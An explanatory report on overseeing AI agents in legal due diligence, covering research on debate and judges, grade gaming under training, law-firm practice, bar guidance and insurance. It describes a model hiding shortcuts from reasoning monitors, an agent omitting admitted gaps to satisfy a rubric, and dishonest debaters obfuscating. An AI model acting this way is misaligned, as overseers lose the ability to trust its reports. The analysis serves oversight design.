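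*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how strong debaters can also win dishonestly, by splitting a question into many smaller claims. They can choose claims so hard to check that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both sides know that one exists. This happened in earlier experiments without anyone planning it. In due diligence, an agent might defend "Tolland has no large tax debts" with 300 claims about individual documents.

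In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of debate, the opponent gives each claim a probability, and the first debater must pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the opponent wins. They prove that an honest opponent can win on average without much more computing power than a dishonest debater. However, the method rejects some true arguments, those that fail if the probabilities change slightly. If a report depends on 300 independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%. The agent would need overlapping evidence, such as a reconciliation of total sales with taxed sales, so that its conclusion doesn't depend on every claim.

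This rule puts the burden of proof where a buyer would want it. So far the theorem behind it covers only idealised debaters, and nobody knows how many sound reports the rule would reject in practice.

### Judges who have already seen the answer

An associate at a law firm normally reads the agent's report before checking it. Two experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that this order is a mistake.

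In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, then questioned a language model they knew was usually right, and answered again. The model answered three of the four questions correctly. People's final answers were 71% accurate, better than their first guesses but below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

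Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no significant difference overall, but it made people more accurate when the model was wrong. That comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating. It is still the more relevant result for due diligence, where the losses come from the few reports that are wrong.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, showed them GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and asked for about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to check. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help.

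The research made people more confident in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. The later participants showed the same pattern even though they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A group of ten who never saw the model's answers also reached 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 other participants.

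The associate on the Tolland deal could easily have been misled in the same way, since every correct return among the cited pages would have made the associate more confident in a false conclusion. In a fairer check, the associate would investigate the question before reading the agent's answer. Writing down a guess beforehand is probably not enough, because the freelancers did that too.

Lawyers may do better than these participants, who mostly knew little about the subjects. In an earlier experiment, people working with a model outperformed both the model and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that people had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. An experienced tax lawyer also has knowledge that an agent may lack. That advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows, and both experiments used models that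 are now several generations old.

What the judges could see, and the kind of error they had to catch, limits how far all of these results apply to due diligence:

| Experiment | What the judge could see | Error tested |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, code | The complete program, without comments | A fault in the code |
| Engels and colleagues, debate | A transcript of the debate | A wrong answer |
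| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | The complete maths problem and the arguments | A wrong answer |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | The question and a conversation with the model | A wrong answer |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | The question, the model's reasoning and the internet | A wrong answer |

No judge in these experiments had to notice an omission in a long report. That task is probably harder, since the judges at least knew which question to think about.

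### How training weakens a grade

Training on a grade can spoil a surrogate that used to work. Suppose a report's grade is the sum of two things, its content and its polish. Among human reports, content varies with a standard deviation of 2 points and polish with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. The expected improvement in content for each extra point of grade is then

2² ÷ (2² + 1²) = 0.8.

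Among reports written by people, one that scores 3 points higher than another is on average 2.4 points better in content, so the grade is a decent guide. Suppose the firm then trains an agent to raise this grade. Training raises it by whatever route is easiest, and improving polish is usually easier than finding hidden debts. Even if every partner grades carefully, the agent could gain 3 points entirely from polish, and the firm would expect a 2.4-point improvement in content and get none.

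In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reported a case of a penalty going wrong. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see whether a model is cheating on its task. In one training run, Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who used the reasoning as a surrogate for the model's conduct would have seen the fall in open discussion as a great improvement. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

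A law firm could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its rubric deducts points when the agent reports that it did not open a folder. The agent can avoid the deduction by opening the folder or by leaving out the admission, which is less work. The partner would then lose the most useful warning in the report. A better rubric would give no penalty for an admitted gap and a large penalty for one that appears in the software's log but not in the report.

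It also helps to keep at least one measure out of training. The firm could train on the rubric and planted issues, and use the specialists' answers to random questions only for evaluation. If the rubric score rises but the specialists still find as many omissions, the agent is learning to satisfy the rubric. This protection slowly weakens if the firm keeps discarding agents that do badly on the specialists' measure, because that also selects for agents that score well on it.

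### Rechecking the grade against what happened

Supporters of surrogates reasonably reply that a surrogate doesn't have to be perfect if someone checks it against late outcomes and corrects it. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that later researchers know which early measures to trust. If an 18-month employment record has predicted long-term results for many job programmes, it will probably do so for the next one.

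For due diligence, the firm would need to record each report's original grade, the person or the agent and version that wrote it, and the eventual result. It could then repeat the test from the job programme by checking whether the agent's reports missed more problems than human reports with the same grade. The corrections for outcomes not yet known also apply here.

The main obstacle is the small number of deals. In the example of the better-looking reports, the firm has to detect a difference between 5% and 7.4% among reports graded good. With the usual 5% significance and 80% power, this takes about 1,600 such reports from each kind of reviewer, even if the firm learns about every miss. If only one miss in four leads to a claim, the firm has to compare 1.25% with 1.85%, which takes about 6,600. At 120 deals a year, one firm would need more than 50 years. Claims over undisclosed issues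 would lengthen the wait.

Rereading a random selection of old data rooms is much faster than waiting for claims, and the firm can compare the new findings with the original grades. A modest sample is enough to expose a serious failure. If 15% of the agent's well-graded reports miss something, compared with 5% of human ones, checking about 140 of each would probably show the difference. This is a little over a year's work for the firm, and several firms could share the task if they agreed on a common grading scale.

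The firm also has to repeat the check whenever it trains the agent further on the grade, because a good grade may not mean the same thing after the training. If a model is in use for nine months, the rereading has to start in the first weeks, while the firm can still act on the result.

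## How firms and insurers supervise agent reviews now

Law firms that use AI agents say that lawyers oversee the work, but they seldom explain publicly what the lawyers look at. No firm seems to have published how often this oversight catches mistakes, so most of the evidence consists of announcements about what firms intend to do. More is known about who pays when a review fails, because insurers have to put their terms in writing.

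### The Ropes & Gray tool

Ropes & Gray's project with OpenAI is the clearest public example of a large firm building an agent for due diligence. According to Sugue, the tool will review a data room by following the same steps as the firm's lawyers, flag exceptions, and produce in hours a report that now takes a team several days. The firm wants its lawyers to spend the time saved on legal analysis, deal structure and advice to clients. Ropes & Gray was already adapting other companies' AI tools for this kind of work. Its chair, Julie Jones, called the firm's lawyers "systems integrators for our clients" in a statement from Ropes & Gray (2025).

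The September 2026 announcement included no error rate or deployment date. The firm promises attorney oversight at every stage, which could mean that a lawyer reads the important files independently, or that a lawyer reads the report and follows its citations. A lawyer would have had a good chance of finding Tolland's debt only by reading the files independently. LEXI's developers are more specific, saying that their lawyers confirm each document's type and review each answer before it enters the report.

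Ropes & Gray also wants to make early review more consistent by building its own method into the tool. One associate may forget to compare sales with tax permits while another remembers. If the firm's method omits that comparison, the agent will probably omit it on every deal. The firm could correct all later reviews by adding one line to the method, but only after it discovers the omission.

Astra for Law combines OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model with a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis. OpenAI reported that it answered 54% of 200 legal research questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). This is good evidence that the index helps with research, but a poor guide to whether an agent would notice a tax debt that nobody had asked about.

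### Accounts from other firms

Other large firms report wide use but few results. Willkie (2026) announced that it is rolling out ChatGPT Enterprise firmwide and plans to build its own tools with OpenAI. *How Fasken helped build Legora's AI tool it now uses firmwide* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the Canadian firm Fasken helped the software company Legora develop an agent platform now deployed to nearly 1,000 lawyers. Sullivan & Cromwell's tool compares a new agreement with the firm's negotiating guides and earlier contracts, then proposes changes.

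Several of these tools may miss the same problems. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) lists Harvey and Legora among the customers that will be able to build on the product. If the buyer's lawyers and the insurer's underwriter both use software built on the same model, the underwriter's reading of the report is a less independent check than it appears.

The most enthusiastic account comes from Christopher Kercher, a litigator at Quinn Emanuel, who told Fortune (2026) that the platform he built on Anthropic's Claude for a trial produced work far beyond what he would have done alone. His assessment covers only the work he could see. The same article reports that Sullivan & Cromwell had recently submitted a bankruptcy court filing containing an AI hallucination (something the system made up), which rival lawyers found. Unlike rival lawyers in court, a seller has no reason to point out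 what the buyer's due diligence report leaves out.

Lawyers at McDermott Will & Schulte are more sceptical. In a Bloomberg Government opinion article, *AI’s Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026), they warn that tools trained on standard contracts will miss subtle risks in specialised clauses, and that relying too much on them could lead to fraud and warranty claims after closing. They offer no measurements, and their claim that AI can't pick up on subtle ambiguities is too sweeping for current models. Their warning about claims after closing is more plausible, although the claims data can't yet confirm it.

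Two surveys suggest that oversight may be weaker than the announcements imply. In a survey by LexisNexis, which sells AI tools to lawyers, 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms said they were completely dependent on AI, according to LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026). The D.C. Bar cites a survey in which 54% of firms had no structured AI training. Neither survey measured how carefully anyone checked an agent's work.

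| Account | Kind of evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sugue, on Ropes & Gray | Announcement | A large firm is building a diligence agent |
| Willkie | Announcement | Another firm is adopting OpenAI's tools |
| Wilbur, on Fasken | Press feature | Use across a whole firm |
| Fortune, on Quinn Emanuel | Interview | One lawyer's satisfaction |
| Bloomberg Government | Opinion | Some plausible risks |
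| LawFuel and the D.C. Bar | Surveys | Heavy reliance and patchy training |
| Riley, on Astra for Law | Measured result | Accuracy in legal research |

There seems to be no public figure for how often lawyers correct or overrule any diligence agent in use. Such a figure would be useful but easy to misread. Suppose an agent produces 200 findings a month, 10 of them wrong, and the lawyers catch six, for a correction rate of 3%. If a new model gets 20 of its 200 findings wrong and the lawyers, who have come to trust it, catch only six, the rate is still 3%. A firm can tell the two situations apart by putting errors into a few findings before the lawyers see them and counting how many they catch.

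### What lawyers have to check

Professional guidance in America mostly applies existing duties to AI. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* states that AI creates no new ethical duties and, citing the ABA, that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) says that Alabama's opinion also covers agents.

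The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires lawyers to oversee a system more closely as it becomes more autonomous, and to reassess its capabilities periodically because updates can change them. Lawyers must review and approve all of an agent's outputs and decisions. The guidance warns that outputs may be "incomplete" as well as false, and it defines competence as more than removing invented material.

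Reviewing every output is still much less work than reviewing the data room. If the Tolland report cites 100 documents and an associate spends five minutes on each, the check takes about eight hours. Reading all 4,000 documents at three minutes each would take 200 hours. But an associate could verify every sentence in the report without opening the sales spreadsheet, and still become more confident, as the human judges did in the earlier experiments.

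California's wording can be read to cover omissions. It forbids lawyers to let an agent make "substantive legal determinations" without meaningful supervision. When the agent left Tolland's tax folder, it had in effect determined that sales tax raised no issue. If that counts as a substantive legal determination, the lawyer has to review what the agent dismissed as well as what it reported, so the agent must list the questions it closed and why it closed each one. For Tolland, the entry might read "sales tax: returns filed on time in all four permit states". A tax lawyer reading that might well ask whether the company sold in any other states.

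The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is less strict about tools made for lawyers. According to an article in the National Law Review, the opinion allows that such a tool "may require less independent verification or review", particularly when a lawyer's earlier experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results. Mississippi's bar copied the passage. The article argues that a bar should not start by trusting a technology that produces plausible falsehoods.

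In due diligence, a firm's past experience also gives it very little information about omissions. Suppose a firm has used an agent on 120 deals over the past year and the agent missed a serious issue in six of them. If one miss in four eventually leads to a claim and the claims follow Aon's timing, there is about a two-in-three chance that the firm has not yet heard about any of the six. In that case the agent's record would look perfect, and the ABA's wording would seem to justify checking its work less.

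An Oregon State Bar opinion on agents that handle enquiries from new clients takes a different approach. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the lawyer must supervise the company that provides the service, and the opinion does not treat the agent as an assistant. A law firm that took this approach to due diligence would ask the vendor what share of planted defects its agent finds and request notice of every model change. Both requests are sensible, but they don't replace a check on the particular deal.

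### Who pays for a missed issue

Tolland receives the $4.9 million bill, so the buyer bears the loss first. It notified its warranty insurer in month 19. If the insurer takes one to three years to pay, the money arrives between months 31 and 55, up to 29 months after the bill.

With a retention of $1 million, the insurer pays $3.9 million if it accepts the whole loss. If it refuses to cover the $1.39 million of tax that built up after closing, it pays about $2.5 million and leaves the buyer to bear $2.4 million. The seller probably pays nothing, because sellers in insured deals often negotiate away most of their liability except for fraud, and Tolland's finance staff may not have known about the tax.

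The buyer could try to recover its share from the law firm, but it would face the problems of proof and timing described earlier. The law firm would then seek compensation from the software vendor and probably recover very little. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees, and many disclaim any promise that the output is accurate or complete. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $400,000 a year for the agent could recover only about that much in total for errors across all its deals, even if it proved that the vendor broke the contract.

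Law firms can't easily pass this limit on to their clients. American ethics rules generally forbid lawyers from limiting their malpractice liability in advance unless the client has an independent lawyer for that agreement, and some states are stricter. This leaves the vendor, which can do the most to improve the agent, with the least money at stake. The buyer has the most at stake and may not know which model read the files.

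### AI exclusions and the date of the claim

Insurers have begun to exclude losses involving AI, but not all of these exclusions apply to due diligence errors. *Insurance Gaps Mean Tech Acquisitions Can Inherit AI Liabilities* (Walter, 2026) describes three standard clauses, dated January 2026, that insurers can add to general liability policies. They exclude bodily injury, property damage, and in some versions personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A missed tax debt is a purely financial loss, so these clauses should not affect whether it is covered.

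The insurer W.R. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion is more worrying because it extends to errors and omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional services. If a law firm's malpractice policy had a similar clause, the insurer could refuse to pay a claim over an issue that an agent missed. Walter's article covers the policies of companies being acquired, so it is not evidence that lawyers' insurers have adopted such a clause.

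The delay makes this risk harder to manage because errors and omissions policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, whenever the mistake happened, as the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains in an interview (Zorz, 2026, *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*). Lawyers' malpractice policies generally work this way too. Suppose the law firm's policy had no AI exclusion when the agent reviewed Tolland, but its insurer added one at a later renewal. If the buyer then sues in month 30, the later policy applies, and the firm has no cover for work it believed was insured at the time.

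Such policies often let a firm report a problem before anyone makes a claim, and any later claim is then handled under the policy in force at the time of the report. But a firm can only report a problem it knows about. If the firm had reread Tolland's data room in month 6 and found the debt, it could have notified its insurer under the older policy. This gives firms a financial reason to look for their own mistakes, which partly offsets their reluctance to create evidence against themselves.

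A policy may also have a retroactive date and exclude work done before it. A firm that changes insurers should make sure the new policy's date is early enough to cover the agent's old reviews.

Warranty insurers seem to worry mainly about the AI that the acquired company uses. Walter reports that when the buyer's investigation of that AI is thin, underwriters push for broad exclusions covering how the company develops, uses and governs it. An underwriter could likewise exclude sales tax after a thin review, whether a person or an agent did the review. It is less clear how often underwriters ask whether an agent did the review or which documents it opened.

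Insurers that cover AI companies now ask for records such as bias tests and rules for human review. Halbreich warns that a company's answers can become warranties that the insurer later uses to deny a claim. A law firm should be equally careful about stating on an insurance application that "a lawyer reviews all AI output". If the associate checked only the cited pages of the Tolland report, the insurer might argue the statement was false.

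The exclusions are also a new kind of issue for reviewers to find. According to Walter, buyers typically ask the seller for insurance policies, certificates and claims histories, but not for the schedule of later amendments, where an AI exclusion would appear. The seller can truthfully say that all its policies are in force. An agent that reads the certificates and reports that insurance is in order would make much the same mistake as the Tolland agent.

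### Keeping someone answerable for years

Several arrangements keep money at risk after closing, but most of them put pressure on somebody other than the reviewer:

| Arrangement | Whose money is at risk | Usual length | Covers an audit in month 19? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The seller's | About a year | No |
| Warranty insurance | The insurer's, and the buyer's up to the retention | Three years, or six for tax | Yes |
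| Malpractice liability in New York | The law firm's and its insurer's | Three years from the error | Yes, if the buyer sues in time |
| Deferred pay, held for three years | The responsible partner's | As agreed | Yes |

None of them would cover an audit in year seven. Escrow gives the seller a reason to disclose problems, but it releases the money when only about half of the notices have arrived. Malpractice insurance makes the client more likely to get paid, but it could make the law firm less careful if the firm had no retention.

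Deferred pay puts pressure on the person who decides how much checking to do, but the amounts would have to be large. Suppose a firm holds back $100,000 of a partner's pay for three years and cancels it if the review turns out to have missed a serious issue. If one miss in four surfaces in that time, a miss costs the partner $25,000 on average. A $10,000 check by a tax specialist that lowers the chance of a miss from 5% to 3% would then save the partner only $500 on average. If a surfaced miss costs the buyer $4 million, the same check saves the buyer an average of $20,000, twice what it costs, but the deferred pay gives the partner almost no reason to order it.

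Nobody seems to have measured whether escrow or deferred pay makes due diligence more careful. The closest evidence is Aobdia's finding that auditors worked harder after a bad inspection. This finding suggests rereading a share of recent reviews, with consequences for the partner. If the second reader catches 80% of misses, the firm would have to reread about 31% of its reviews to match the one-in-four chance that a miss is discovered by waiting. Rereading is expensive, but the partner would learn of a mistake within weeks, perhaps while the firm was still using the same agent.

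The threat of a later penalty can't make the agent itself more careful, because a model keeps no money and may be out of use before the penalty falls due. The penalty has to work through the people who choose, instruct and check the agent. A law firm could also hold back part of the vendor's fee until specialists have reread a sample of the agent's reviews. That would give the vendor a reason to care about omissions without waiting for a tax audit.

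### The records a late outcome needs

When the insurer finds the spreadsheet in month 28, the law firm can learn a good deal from the Tolland review if it kept the right records. Besides the data room as it stood before closing, it needs six records of the review itself:

| Record | What it would show for Tolland |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which other deals the same model reviewed |
| Instructions | Whether anyone told the agent to limit its work on tax |
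| Documents opened, in order | That it opened both the permit list and the spreadsheet |
| Findings, including drafts | That it never raised Texas, even in a draft |
| Reviewer's edits and files opened | That the associate checked only the cited pages |
| Stated confidence | How sure the agent was that sales tax was in order |

With these records, the firm can establish in an afternoon that the agent read both documents but failed to connect them, so telling it to open more files would not help. The firm can also rule out that the seller hid the spreadsheet or that the associate deleted a warning.

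The records also show which other reviews may contain the same mistake. The firm has done about 270 other reviews since Tolland. Suppose the log shows that the same model version did 90 of them, and that in 30 of those it closed the sales tax question before opening the sales figures and never went back to it. A tax specialist can start with those 30. At two hours each, rechecking them would take 60 hours, compared with 540 for all 270. Some of those buyers may still have time to correct their tax registrations or notify an insurer.

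Without the records, the firm has only the finished report and the bill. If it still has the data room, it can establish that somebody missed the debt and test its current agent on the same files, but it can't find out why the old review failed. If the data room is gone too, the firm may not know whether the seller disclosed the sales. It might then tell its agents to read more of the tax folder, even though the error had a different cause.

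A confidence figure for a single review is almost useless, because a careful agent can be unlucky, but it becomes informative over many questions. If specialists find 12 omissions in 600 answers, as in the earlier example, an average confidence of 98% was accurate. An average of 99.5% was too high, because it implies only three omissions, and the firm should stop using the agent's confidence to decide what to check.

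### Why firms delete them

The most obvious reason to delete stored copies is confidentiality, since they can leak. California's guidance tells lawyers to make reasonable efforts to learn how an AI product stores and shares what they enter. It also warns that an agent with access to a firm's systems could carry information from one client's matter into another. Clients may also have their own rules. Latham & Watkins is working with OpenAI on permissions, client instructions and barriers between client matters.

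Vendors respond to these concerns by storing less. According to Riley, OpenAI offers eligible firms zero data retention on its API, the connection through which a firm's own software uses the model. This protects clients, but OpenAI will have no copy of the log when Texas sends its bill, so the firm's own software has to save one during the review.

Confidentiality agreements with sellers commonly require a bidder to return or destroy the documents if the deal falls through. This matters little for learning from late errors, because a failed bid has no later outcome to learn from. If the deal closes, the buyer owns the company and its records, and can let its lawyers keep a copy. The parties often save the data room at closing anyway, because a later dispute may depend on what the seller disclosed.

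Fear of lawsuits is probably harder to overcome. A log showing that the agent opened both documents would help the buyer prove malpractice, but it might also let the warranty insurer argue that the buyer's side knew about the debt. That argument looks weak where the policy requires actual knowledge by named people, because no person had connected the two documents. It would be stronger if the agent had written "no Texas permit?" in its notes and an associate had read them. Buyers and lawyers may therefore both prefer short records, although such a log would protect the firm if the seller had not provided the spreadsheet.

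Once a firm expects a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting relevant records, but a firm that doesn't know it missed an issue has no reason to expect one. If the firm deletes agent logs after 12 months, it will delete the Tolland log in month 10 or 11, more than eight months before Texas opens its audit. Keeping logs for six years after closing would match the length of the buyer's tax cover.

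A firm can reduce the risk by keeping the log separately from the documents. For each action, the log needs only the time, a file number and a hash. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. At 200 characters per action, the agent's 5,000 actions would take up about one megabyte. Someone who stole the log would learn little about Tolland. The firm could still match the log to the buyer's copy of the data room and see exactly what the agent had opened. The findings, drafts and edits contain confidential information, so they belong in the client's file, under the same protection as the report.
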